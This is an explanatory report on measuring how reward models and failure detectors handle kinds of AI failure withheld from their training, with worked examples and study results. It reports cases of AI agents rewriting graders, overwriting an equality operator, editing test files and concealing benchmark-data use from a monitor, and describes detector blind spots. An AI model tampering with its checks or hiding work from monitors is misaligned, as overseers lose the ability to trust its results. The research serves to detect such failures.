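# Testing reward models and failure detectors on kinds of AI failure they were not trained on

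## Reward models, failure detectors and the problem of new failures

Developers of large language models use other models to judge their outputs. A reward model gives an output a numerical score, which developers use to rank candidate answers or to train another model. A failure detector estimates whether an output is a failure, so that an operator can block it or send it to a human reviewer. Both depend on examples or descriptions of bad behaviour that people already know about. AI systems later misbehave in other ways, and developers want to know beforehand how accurately a reward model or detector will judge them. One way to find out is to remove every example of a known kind of failure from the training data, then test the trained model on that kind of failure.

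Many of the failures at issue are cases of reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines eleven public datasets, uses the term for behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task. Current systems vary widely in how often they do this. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan measured a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 test scenarios, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

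### Learning a score from pairs

The most common kind of reward model learns from comparisons. A person reads a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one. The developer adds a small linear layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of the prompt and a response y into a single number, r(x, y). The developer then trains the combined model to give chosen responses higher numbers than rejected ones.

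The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training rule from the Bradley-Terry model of preference. That model gives each item a positive strength p, and takes the probability that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 to be p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing through by the first term gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

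The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the human choice. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) = log(1 + e^(r(x, y_r) − r(x, y_c))).

A pair in which the chosen response leads by 2 points costs 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the pair costs 2.13.

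The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and no particular score separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application to summaries of Reddit posts, shifted the scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. This provides a reference point but not a threshold for failure.

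The loss also does not specify why one response is better, so a model can lower it by using any feature of the text that predicts the human choice. The larger reward model in the Reddit work was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators chose that version 76.4% of the time.

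### Detectors

A detector can learn from outputs that are labeled individually rather than compared in pairs. If f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean output, and p is the detector's estimated probability of failure, the usual loss is −[f log p + (1 − f) log(1 − p)]. Unlike a pairwise score, p describes a single output, and an operator can set a threshold on it. Quan and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, in this way to answer YES or NO when asked whether a transcript contains reward hacking. Their suspicion score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

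Other detectors are not trained on labelled failures. The operator gives a general-purpose language model a transcript and written instructions, and asks it for a verdict or a probability. The "known" failures are then the ones the instructions describe, plus any the model learned about in its original training. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested such a detector on a failure its instructions did not describe. In this small study, an agent reconciled delivery orders and saw a score equal to the share of orders in its chosen scope that it had marked complete. The instructions named two ways of cheating: dropping required orders from the scope and marking orders complete without evidence. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged all ten scripted episodes of these. It flagged none of five episodes, and later none of 25 more, in which the agent padded the scope with orders outside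 the task, although its explanations usually described the padding correctly. A prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score did not help. Scripted episodes of a single exploit cannot establish how common such misses are, but they show that a model can describe a new failure without classifying it as one.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used logistic regression on the activations at the last token of a user's message. Such a probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector and w and b are learned weights. Fomin's probes were meant to detect malicious prompts, but a probe for bad outputs is built the same way. Probes are simple to train but require access to the model's internals, which customers using commercial models normally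 lack.

### Failure families and a running example

A failure family is a group of failures that share a mechanism. The literature has no settled name for such a group. Quan and colleagues use the term "behaviour categories", while the judge instructions in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, use "mechanism families".

Suppose a developer trains a detector on two families of failure, hard-coded test answers and flattery. In the hard-coding case, an agent asked to write a sorting function writes one that recognises the three lists in the test file and returns the stored answer for each. In the flattery case, a user shares a weak business plan, and the model praises it because the user plainly hopes for praise. The developer then runs the detector on an agent that leaves the sorting function broken and rewrites its grading function so that every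 submission passes.

Agents do tamper with the code that grades them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 overwrote the equality operator of PyTorch, a software library, so that the grader compared 1 with 1 instead of the original two values. It also describes a run in which the model submitted a minimal program for every problem and replaced the real evaluator with a stub that always reported success. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports a case in which Gemini modified the test file before running the tests for the last time.

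When a model rewrites the grader, the submitted code contains no stored answers and the transcript contains no praise. If the detector learned to look for those surface signs, nothing in this case should raise its suspicion score. If it learned something closer to "the measured result went up and the work was not done", it may well catch the new case. Both versions of the detector could do equally well on hard-coding and flattery, so testing on those two families will not show which version was learned.

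Grader rewriting is not especially hard to detect in itself. Quan and colleagues found that four of the general-purpose models they tried classified examples of reward tampering with 98–100% accuracy without extra training, though all the examples came from one dataset built around an arithmetic game. This family of failures is new relative to the detector's training set, but the underlying language model may already have been trained on text about tampering.

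### Three measures

AUROC is the probability that a random failure gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean output, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the detector scores three transcripts with rewritten graders at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean transcripts at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all four clean transcripts, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The failure therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

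The false-positive rate is the share of clean outputs that the detector wrongly flags, and it depends on the threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags one clean transcript in four, a rate of 0.25, and catches two of the three failures. Small differences in this rate matter when most outputs are clean. At a common threshold, Quan and colleagues measured 0.022 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 0.353 for GPT-5 Nano. On 10,000 clean outputs, those rates would produce 220 and 3,530 false alarms. The clean outputs also have to include honest failures, such as a sorting function that is simply wrong. With one set of instructions, a small Llama monitor in Kezendirane's study caught 13 of 14 exploit attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures.

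A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many failures at the threshold an operator would choose. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 score the transcripts of agents that had exploited their tasks, with and without the agents' written reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered AUROC only from 0.97 to 0.92, but the share of exploits caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 0.82 to 0.44.

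The basic measure for reward models is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. If the better response leads by 2.1, 0.3 and 1.5 points in three pairs and trails by 0.1 in a fourth, the accuracy is 75%; the size of the lead does not count. Guessing gives 50%, but the practical ceiling is often well below 100% because people disagree about which response is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the larger reward model was trained on Reddit posts and tested on news summaries, which were a new type of text but did not test a new kind of failure. It agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs, and the labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%.

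### Two ways to divide the data

If the developer collects 300 examples each of hard-coding, flattery and grader rewriting, and 900 clean outputs, a random split might put 80% of them in the training set and 20% in the test set. The test set would then contain about 60 examples of grader rewriting, and the detector would already have trained on about 240 others. A high score would mean that the detector recognises further examples of the kinds of failure it was trained on.

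In a leave-family-out test, the developer trains the detector on hard-coding, flattery and part of the clean data, then tests it on the rewritten graders and held-out clean outputs. Two more rounds, or folds, withhold flattery and hard-coding in turn. Each fold gives an estimate of how well the detector performs on a kind of failure missing from its training data.

Quan and colleagues argue that random splits within a dataset and tests on withheld datasets measure different things, since a random split tests performance on material similar to the training data. The results can also differ considerably, as when Fomin measured an AUROC of 0.996 with random folds and 0.912 with whole datasets withheld.

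Both of those studies ran leave-source-out tests, in which withholding a dataset may or may not remove a family of failures. Quan and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on six datasets. Only Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game, has examples of reward tampering, so withholding it removes that category. Withholding TRACE, a set of coding-agent transcripts, leaves four other datasets with examples of evaluation gaming, the category that includes hard-coded answers.

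### Why new failures matter more once a policy trains on the score

When a reward model only ranks finished answers, its scores don't affect how often a new kind of failure occurs. But if developers use those scores to train another model, called the policy, high-scoring outputs become more frequent, including any rare failures that the reward model overrates.

The training objective shows how strong this effect can be. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* maximised the reward

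R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is there partly to keep the policy near the kind of output that the reward model saw in its own training. The policy that maximises the average of R gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose that grader rewriting starts at one output in 10,000, that the reward model scores it 2 points above everything else because the transcript ends with all tests passing, and that β is 0.2. The odds of a rewritten grader rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and it becomes the most common thing the policy does. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the pressure is in that direction, and the summarisation researchers did find that with enough optimisation their reward model's scores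 became anti-correlated with human preferences.

A random split would have given almost no warning. If one test pair in 10,000 involves a rewritten grader, a reward model that gets every such pair wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A fold that keeps grader rewriting out of training and then tests on it makes the error obvious.

Developers can train a reward model on cases that people are able to check and hope that its judgement carries over to cases they cannot, but by definition it is hard to measure whether it does. This problem is central to *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023), which proposes testing reward models on shifts that people can check and that resemble the one of real interest. A withheld family of failures similarly stands in for a failure that nobody has yet described, and results on it are a guide to the new failure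 only to the extent that the two are alike.

### Where the method comes from

The procedure comes from domain generalisation, a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on data from several domains, such as different hospitals or cameras, and then has to work in a domain it has not seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) trace the problem to work by Blanchard and colleagues in 2011. In their own image classification experiments, they held out each domain in turn and trained on the rest.

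They use the name "leave-one-domain-out cross-validation" for a slightly different procedure, which chooses a model's settings. The researcher withholds each of the *training* domains in turn, averages the accuracies, picks the settings with the best average, and retrains on all the training domains. The final test domain is not used at any point, and they consider choosing settings by looking at it an invalid way to benchmark. The averaging assumes that training and test domains are drawn from a common distribution over domains. That assumption may not hold for an agent under pressure to find whatever the reward model overrates, because the cases it finds may not be random draws.

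Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tumour images from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different camera traps. WILDS withholds a fixed set of domains in each dataset rather than withholding every domain in turn. Models trained by standard methods performed substantially worse outside the training distribution on every dataset. Because a drop in performance was one of the criteria for including a dataset, this result does not show that every change of domain lowers performance. Fomin credits both works for the protocol and applies it to whole datasets of malicious prompts.

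Testing a detector on a new failure family is harder in one respect than testing it on a new domain, because the thing to be detected also changes. A tumour is the same kind of thing in every hospital, and mostly the staining and the scanner differ. When a developer withholds grader rewriting from training, the detector must have learned what a rewritten grader has in common with a stored answer and an insincere compliment.

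## How failures are sorted into families and withheld

To withhold grader rewriting, a developer must first decide which transcripts count as grader rewriting. An agent might edit a test file, patch the program that runs the tests, or replace the function that computes its score. These could reasonably be grouped as one family, since each interferes with the check instead of doing the work, or as three separate families. Withholding them as one family keeps all three out of the detector's training data. If they are separate families and only one is withheld, the detector trains on two close relatives of the failure it is tested on, which makes the test much easier.

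### One fold, step by step

The procedure starts from a collection of outputs that people or programs have labelled as failures or as clean.

1. Define the families precisely enough that two people would sort the same transcript the same way.
2. Record every family that each failure belongs to. Most belong to one, but an agent can hard-code its answers and then lie about it.
3. Collect clean outputs that resemble the failures in everything else: the same tasks, the same agents, similar length and formatting.
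4. Find duplicates and near-duplicates, and keep each group of them on one side of the split.
5. Choose a family to withhold. Remove it from the training data, and also from the validation data that decide the settings, the threshold and the checkpoint (the saved version of the model that goes forward to the test).
6. Train the detector, fix the threshold, and score the withheld failures together with clean outputs that played no part in training.
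7. Return the family to the data, withhold the next one, and start again from the original model.

Let Gᵢ be the set of families that output i belongs to, which is empty if the output is clean. When the developer withholds family k, output i may enter the training or validation data only if k ∉ Gᵢ and the test set contains no duplicate of i.

The collection in the running example has 300 examples each of hard-coding, flattery and grader rewriting, and 900 clean outputs. If the developer withholds grader rewriting and divides the known failures (hard-coding and flattery) and the clean outputs 60/20/20, the detector is trained on 360 failures and 540 clean outputs, with another 120 failures and 180 clean outputs used for validation. The developer then tests it on all 300 examples of grader rewriting and the last 180 clean outputs. Testing the same detector on the remaining 120 known failures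 measures how well it does on kinds it was trained on. Reward model data comes in pairs, so the developer removes both responses in every pair whose worse response shows the withheld failure.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz insist that settings not be chosen on the test domain, and this rule also covers checkpoints. A developer who keeps the checkpoint that catches the most rewritten graders has not withheld that family of failures.

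Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) applied the full procedure to web security in *Escalate or Close*. They tested fast detectors that read requests to a website and pass suspicious ones to a slower reviewer. Their seven families are kinds of attack, such as SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a form field, and path traversal, which uses file paths like ../../ to reach files outside the folder the site is meant to serve. In each fold, they excluded one family from training, recalibration (which turns raw scores into probabilities) and the choice of every threshold.

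They also scored the same traversal attacks twice, once with other traversal attacks in the detector's training data and once without, which isolates the effect of withholding. ModernBERT, a 149-million-parameter language model that they fine-tuned as a detector, sent 99.8% of the attacks to the reviewer in the first case and 55.4% in the second. A simpler detector based on short character sequences fell from 97.3% to 2.1%. Both detectors were allowed to send 5% of harmless requests to the reviewer in each case.

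One training run per fold would have been misleading. Across ten runs with identical data and settings, ModernBERT missed between 50% and 81% of the withheld traversal attacks, although every run caught at least 98.4% of the known ones.

The study also shows why thresholds belong on the list in step 5. The main threshold was the score that 5% of harmless requests exceed, so it did not depend on any attacks. A second rule used known attacks to set a threshold that should let at most 5% of attacks through as harmless. That guarantee applies only to attacks that resemble the known ones. With ModernBERT, the rule let through 65% of withheld traversal attacks.

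### What the families are based on

A developer can group failures by how the agent cheats, what it interferes with, the dataset they come from, the kind of task, or the format of the response. In practice these groupings overlap. For example, the six categories in RH-Detect, Quan and colleagues' benchmark, describe both the type of a behaviour and its target. The table lists the categories and the number of examples (failures plus clean outputs) in the six datasets they used to train and test detectors.

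| Category | What the model does | Examples | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output style gaming | Pads or decorates a response to please a superficial measure | 2,261 | School of Reward Hacks, Jozdien |
| Evaluation gaming | Passes an automated check without a genuine solution | 1,976 | School of Reward Hacks, Jozdien, TRACE, MALT, Matonski |
| Deception | Conceals what it did or how it got a result | 407 | MALT |
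| Reward tampering | Changes the code that computes its reward | 334 | Countdown-Code |
| Environment exploitation | Interferes with the infrastructure around the check, such as timeouts or files | 43 | TRACE, MALT |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user regardless of the facts | 0 | Multiple-choice datasets only |

Only two of these categories would make a clean leave-family-out test. Withholding reward tampering or deception also removes a whole dataset, with its own tasks and transcript style, so if the detector then did badly, the cause could be either the new mechanism or the new source. Environment exploitation has too few examples for a reliable estimate. Sycophancy appears only as multiple-choice questions, so testing on it would also change the format. That change alone can make a detector fail. A detector that Quan and colleagues trained on multiple-choice items had an AUROC of 0.492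 on free-form responses.

The boundaries between families are also hard to place. Evaluation gaming includes modifying tests, environment exploitation includes patching a test runner, and reward tampering includes overwriting a grading function. In Countdown-Code, a transcript counts as a hack if the agent has rewritten the test file and removed the check on which numbers it used. The benchmark classifies this as reward tampering, but it classifies agents that modify tests in TRACE as evaluation gaming. A developer who used these labels to withhold "reward tampering" from training would still be training on agents that edit tests, so a good score would be weaker evidence of generalization to new mechanisms than the label suggests.

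Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built a benchmark for reward models called RewardHackBench, with 1,203 pairs of a good response and a hacked one. It has 13 patterns in five groups:

- surface mimicry, where the response invokes fake or unsupported authority
- broken reasoning, where it leaves out a required step or reverses a burden of proof
- sycophantic hacking, where it agrees too readily with the user or drops caveats it should have kept
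- off-topic answers to a related but different prompt
- style over substance, where polished writing covers an error

The first three groups cover law, policy and compliance, and the last two cover general tasks.

Most of RewardHackBench withholds no pattern from training. Each legal pattern's pairs are split into 20% for training, 10% for development and 70% for testing, so adjusting a reward model on the training pairs can expose it to every legal pattern before the test. Liu and colleagues reserved the off-topic and style groups entirely for testing, but these come from an older benchmark of general instructions, so the kind of failure, the subject matter and the source all change at once.

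### Coarse and fine divisions

A developer could withhold just one of the 13 patterns, such as "hedge stripping", and leave the other two sycophantic patterns in the training data, or withhold all three. Withholding all three is a harder test and closer to encountering a really unfamiliar failure. But it leaves fewer folds, and it averages over patterns that may have little in common. One reward model in the benchmark preferred the good response in an average of 65% of pairs across the sycophantic group, but the rate was 99% for one pattern and 21% for hedge stripping.

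Fine divisions have the opposite problem. TRACE sorts its failures into 54 subcategories, so withholding one could leave dozens of similar ones in training. Even a family that looks narrow can contain different kinds of failure. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that ModernBERT labelled 76% of withheld plain-text traversal attacks harmless with high confidence, but only 34% of those in one unusual character encoding.

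The effect of family size is easiest to see in work on deepfakes. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (Collins, Li and Nguyen, 2026) used 22 datasets to compare ways of combining four existing detectors, each of which estimates the probability that a video is fake. The simplest way is to average the four probabilities, with or without weights. Another is to use a "router" that learns to weight the detectors differently for each video. A third is to train a new classifier on the detectors' internal features. The four detectors stayed fixed, so the folds withheld data only from the calibration and combining steps.

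Under random folds, the new classifier beat the weighted average by 3.71 percentage points of AUROC. Its lead fell to 1.19 points when the researchers withheld one dataset at a time, and to 0.28 points when they withheld whole groups of datasets that share people or genuine footage. The 0.28-point lead was not significant in any of three runs. The router's lead over the plain average also shrank across these three splits, from 0.36 to 0.16 to −0.07 points. Most of the classifier's apparent advantage came from the way the data were divided, though with only twelve groups, the test could have missed a modest real benefit.

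Collins and colleagues call these groups "dataset families". This report would call them sources, because the datasets in each group share material and may contain many kinds of manipulation. The researchers also tried withholding one kind of manipulation at a time, which is the closest their study comes to withholding a mechanism. The classifier regained its lead, at 2.57 points. The training data still included genuine videos from the same dataset as the withheld manipulation, along with fakes made by other methods, so the classifier could adapt to that dataset before the test.

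The same thing could happen with AI failures. Suppose a developer removes the Countdown-Code transcripts with rewritten graders from training but leaves the honest ones in. The detector can then learn what normal work looks like in that game and flag whatever departs from it. Removing the honest transcripts too prevents this, but then both the mechanism and the source are new to the detector. Running the fold with and without the honest transcripts in training would show how much each contributes, but it requires training the detector twice.

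### Redrawing the boundaries

Any grouping is partly a judgement, so a careful study should check whether another grouping would have changed its conclusions. Collins and colleagues treated one dataset, DFDM, as a separate group until an audit found that it shared genuine videos with the Celeb-DF series, including 48 of the 178 in one version. They moved it into the Celeb-DF group, which reduced the number of groups from 13 to 12. In one of the three runs, this correction reduced the new classifier's lead from 0.96 points, which was significant, to 0.70 points, which was not.

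They then repeated the analysis of the router and the averages with coarser and finer groups, and both conclusions held. For the coarser version, they merged a borderline dataset into the group whose genuine videos it reuses, which gave 11 groups. For the finer version, they split two groups, which gave 14. The router stayed 0.09 to 0.16 points below the plain average, and the difference was never significant. The weighted average beat the plain one by 0.23 to 0.27 points, and the difference was significant each time.

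This is reassuring about small changes to the groups, but boundaries still matter, because dividing the same data down to single datasets brought back part of the router's apparent lead. A study of reward hacking could run a similar check by merging test modification with reward tampering, repeating the folds, and reporting both results. Moving the category boundaries would not change Quan and colleagues' folds, which withhold datasets, but any future test that withholds the categories themselves would need this check.

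### Withholding a benchmark for the same failure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce particular failures in a small language model. The ten failures they studied included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests) and reward hacking. For each one, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, while another benchmark remained hidden.

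The agents' progress on a benchmark b was the share of the possible improvement that they had achieved:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33. The visible benchmarks came from distinct sources and presented the failure in different ways. For example, one jailbreak benchmark added an adversarial string of characters to harmful requests, another used a role-play persona, and the third reworded the requests. When the agents could train against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

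The hidden benchmark measured the same named failure as the visible ones. An agent working on deception knew that deception was the target, read the literature on it, and was then judged on another deception benchmark. The equivalent in the running example is training a detector on hard-coded sorting functions and testing it on hard-coded answers from a different set of tasks. Such a test shows whether a remedy for a known failure works beyond the examples used to develop it, but it gives no direct evidence about a failure that nobody had named.

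Studies define the categories differently, so "we withheld reward hacking" is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues treat reward hacking, sycophancy and deception as three separate failures, while Quan and colleagues treat sycophancy and deception as kinds of reward hacking. RewardHackBench classifies hedge stripping, the removal of caveats from a response, as sycophantic reward hacking, but it looks much like what Chen and colleagues call concealing uncertainty.

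To keep the benchmark hidden, the researchers never mentioned it in the agents' instructions, blocked access to its data through the operating system, and had a monitoring model check each method's code before training and reject any use of benchmark data. They still excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, which included building training data to imitate a visible benchmark and concealing the use of benchmark data from the monitor.

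They also used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods before running two further tests, one on larger models and one on Petri, a tool that simulates multi-turn conversations to provoke bad behaviour. They acknowledge that this makes the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice, with Petri as the real test. Their separate comparison of the top-ranked method with the untrained model avoids this problem, because for that comparison they ranked the methods using only the visible benchmarks. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

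### Leaks between training and test data

The simplest leak is the same prompt appearing in both the training and test sets. Several of the datasets in RH-Detect give one prompt with both a hacked and a clean response, which a random split could separate. Quan and colleagues computed a hash of each prompt, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and kept prompts with the same hash in the same set. But changing a single word produces a different hash, and they say their audit does not rule out paraphrases or tasks that are similar in meaning.

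Near-duplicates can make the gap between scores on known and withheld families look too large or too small. In the web-attack study, differently encoded versions of one known attack could fall into both training and test data, which would raise the scores on known families. The withheld family was absent from training, so its score could not rise this way, and the gap would look too large. In AI transcripts, the same coding task might appear with hard-coded answers in training and with a rewritten grader in the test. A detector that had learned to flag the task itself would then catch the rewritten grader for the wrong reason, and the gap would look too small.

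Looser matching would help keep variants of one attack from counting as independent evidence. Kisielewicz and colleagues reduced each attack to a skeleton for this purpose. They decoded the attack fully, put it in lower case, and replaced every run of symbols with a space. They used the skeletons to check their statistics and suggest that future work split the data by skeleton. For transcripts, a developer could group examples by task and underlying repository before looking for paraphrases.

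Leakage is harder to notice when an example has two labels. MALT, a set of agent runs published by METR, can label one run as both sabotage and a hard-coded solution. Quan and colleagues give each run a single category by ranking the labels, with sabotage first, and they classify sabotage as deception. This is harmless in their work because they withhold whole datasets. But if a developer used the same categories to withhold evaluation gaming, which includes hard-coding, a run with both labels would stay in the training data as an example of deception. Recording every label, as in step 2, avoids this because the run is then removed from the training data in both the deception and evaluation-gaming folds.

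The clean examples can cause the most trouble, because a detector can succeed by recognising them instead of the failures. For MALT, Quan and colleagues matched 286 hacking runs with 286 clean ones, preferring the same task and model, then a related task, and finally any reviewed clean run. They accept that differences in style may remain. RewardHackBench controls length more tightly. GPT-5-mini rewrote each good legal response to introduce one flaw while preserving its structure, and the hacked versions average 1.01 times the length of the originals. This removes length as a clue, but GPT-5-mini may still leave traces in the wording that are unrelated to the flaw.

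The mismatch can be severe in web traffic data. Kisielewicz and colleagues started from a benchmark that sent every attack in the same bare request. A classifier given only the request's address and field names, and none of the attack text, separated attacks from harmless traffic with an AUROC of 1.000. The researchers therefore inserted each attack into a real recorded request, and the same classifier's AUROC fell to 0.496, about chance.

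A subtler clue remained in attacks from several families, which still contained encoded characters that ordinary browsing rarely produces. A detector could learn the encoding from known families and recognise it in the withheld one. When the researchers decoded everything and retrained the character-sequence detector, it caught 15% of withheld cross-site scripting attacks, down from 88%. ModernBERT's results barely changed. Withholding a family does not help if all the families share an artefact of how the dataset was built.

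The researchers also made "benign twins", attack requests with the malicious part replaced by a legitimate value and everything else unchanged. A version of ModernBERT trained with additional attacks from 2015 to 2024 flagged 99% of attacks from 2025 and 2026, but it also flagged 89% of the twins. A version trained without the additional attacks flagged 2% of the twins. Most of the first version's apparent skill came from recognizing what an automated scanner's requests look like. An equivalent for grader rewriting would be a transcript in which the agent edits the test file for a legitimate reason, such as fixing a typo the user pointed out.

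Finally, the clean set may contain failures that nobody labelled. In one public collection of web traffic, which Kisielewicz and colleagues decided not to use, 46% of the "normal" requests from the busiest client contained an attack. If the clean transcripts include unlabelled cases of rewritten graders, the developer has not withheld that family, because the detector trains on those cases as clean examples.

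### What a pretrained model may already have read

A developer can withhold a failure from the data they control, but the language model underneath a detector may already have been trained on text about that failure. Neither Quan and colleagues nor Collins and colleagues could rule this out for their detectors.

Withholding a family may change nothing when a detector gets no further training. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested two such commercial models, TypeSafe's Jev and Cloudflare's Clef, by asking them whether each request was an attack. The researchers set the 5% threshold using harmless requests, so each model's decisions were the same whichever family they called withheld. Both models caught at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. This result is useful to a company that wants to buy such a detector because it shows how the model handles attacks missing from the company's own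 data. It cannot show how the model would handle a kind of attack missing from its original training data, because the families are public and neither vendor fully discloses its training data.

It helps to specify whether a family was withheld from fine-tuning, calibration, threshold setting, the written instructions, or also the original training. With a prompted detector, a developer may be able to change only the instructions, as in Kezendirane's study of an exploit that the prompt did not describe.

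One way around the problem is to test on failures that appeared after the model was released. Jev caught all nine attacks in the web study that postdated its release, but with so few attacks, the 95% lower bound on its true detection rate is 66%. Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, predates all 423 attacks from 2025 and 2026. It caught 82% of them while flagging about 2% of the benign twins, which is better evidence that a model can detect attacks that were not in its training data. However, these attacks still belong to existing families, because they exploit new vulnerabilities by familiar methods such as SQL injection.

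The opposite approach is to use a model trained before a family existed. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, became public in December 2021 and let attackers run code on a server by getting it to log a short string. Kisielewicz and colleagues planned to test T0, a language model trained before that date, but first required it to reach an AUROC of at least 0.80 on each of two older families. It scored 0.19 and 0.23, which means it rated most of those attacks as less suspicious than harmless requests. A failure on Log4Shell would have reflected T0's weakness as a detector rather than the novelty of the attack, so the test is inconclusive. Old models are often too weak for this purpose, and the problem will be worse for long agent transcripts than for single web requests.

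The researchers also tested hand-written firewall rules from June 2021, six months before Log4Shell became public, and none of them concerned the flaw. The rules still blocked every Log4Shell attack that arrived in an ordinary request field, because one of them, written for a different kind of attack, happened to match the dollar sign and braces that Log4Shell strings contain. That rule did not check request headers, where real attackers could also place the string. When the researchers put the attacks there, the same rules blocked 2% of them.

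## How performance on a withheld family is measured

A leave-family-out test with K families produces K scores. Let Rₖ be the score on family k of a detector that trained without it. R can be AUROC, pairwise accuracy or recall, which is the share of failures that a detector flags at its threshold. Three numbers summarise the folds:

mean = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

worst = the smallest of R₁, …, R_K

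gap = R_random − mean

R_random is the score of the same kind of detector on a random split, and the last line is the generalisation gap.

In an invented example, a detector has a recall of 95% on a random split. When each of four families is withheld in turn, it catches 90% of hard-coded answers, 80% of flattery, 40% of rewritten graders, and 10% of cases where agents report tests they never ran. Mean recall on the withheld families is 55%, the gap from the random split is 40 points, and recall on the worst family is 10%.

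The mean is useful for comparing two detectors on the same families, but 55% doesn't describe the detector's performance on any of these four. A developer who plans to train a policy against the detector should worry most about the worst score, 10%, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the detector overlooks. But the worst score can only fall or stay the same as a study adds families, so a detector tested on twelve families will tend to look worse than an equally good one tested on four. The family with the worst score also tends to be one whose estimate came out low by chance.

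Recall on the random split and recall on withheld families should be measured at the same false-positive rate, since any detector can raise its recall by flagging more outputs. They also need the same weighting, because a random test set contains each family in proportion to its size, while the mean over folds counts every family equally. The simplest remedy is to calculate random-split recall for each family separately and average the results.

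### Withheld attacks in network traffic

Zaro (2026, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*) ran this kind of test on four detectors of network attacks. Each example is a flow, a record of one connection reduced to 82 numbers such as packet counts and timings. The detectors were two that combine many decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost) and two neural networks (a convolutional network, 1D-CNN, and a transformer, FT-Transformer). Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless flows and repeated everything with five random seeds, which changed the data split, the sampled flows and the networks' starting weights.

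On a random split, every detector caught at least 99.9% of attacks. The table gives the recall on each family when that family was absent from training, averaged over the seeds.

| Withheld family | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (flooding a server) | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service (flooding from many machines) | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
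| Port scan (probing for open services) | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Brute force (guessing passwords) | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet (traffic from hijacked machines) | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Mean | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The gaps therefore range from 24 to 77 points, and results on the random split did not predict how large each detector's gap would be. Zaro suggests that every detector caught distributed floods because they resemble the ordinary floods still in the training data. But the resemblance did not help in the other direction, since both neural networks trained on distributed floods and still missed about 96% of ordinary ones.

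Weighting every flow equally, instead of every family, raises XGBoost's average from 40.2% to 70.0%, because the two flooding families supply most of the test flows. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, notes that pooling rows favours the groups with the most records, and advises authors to state which weighting they chose.

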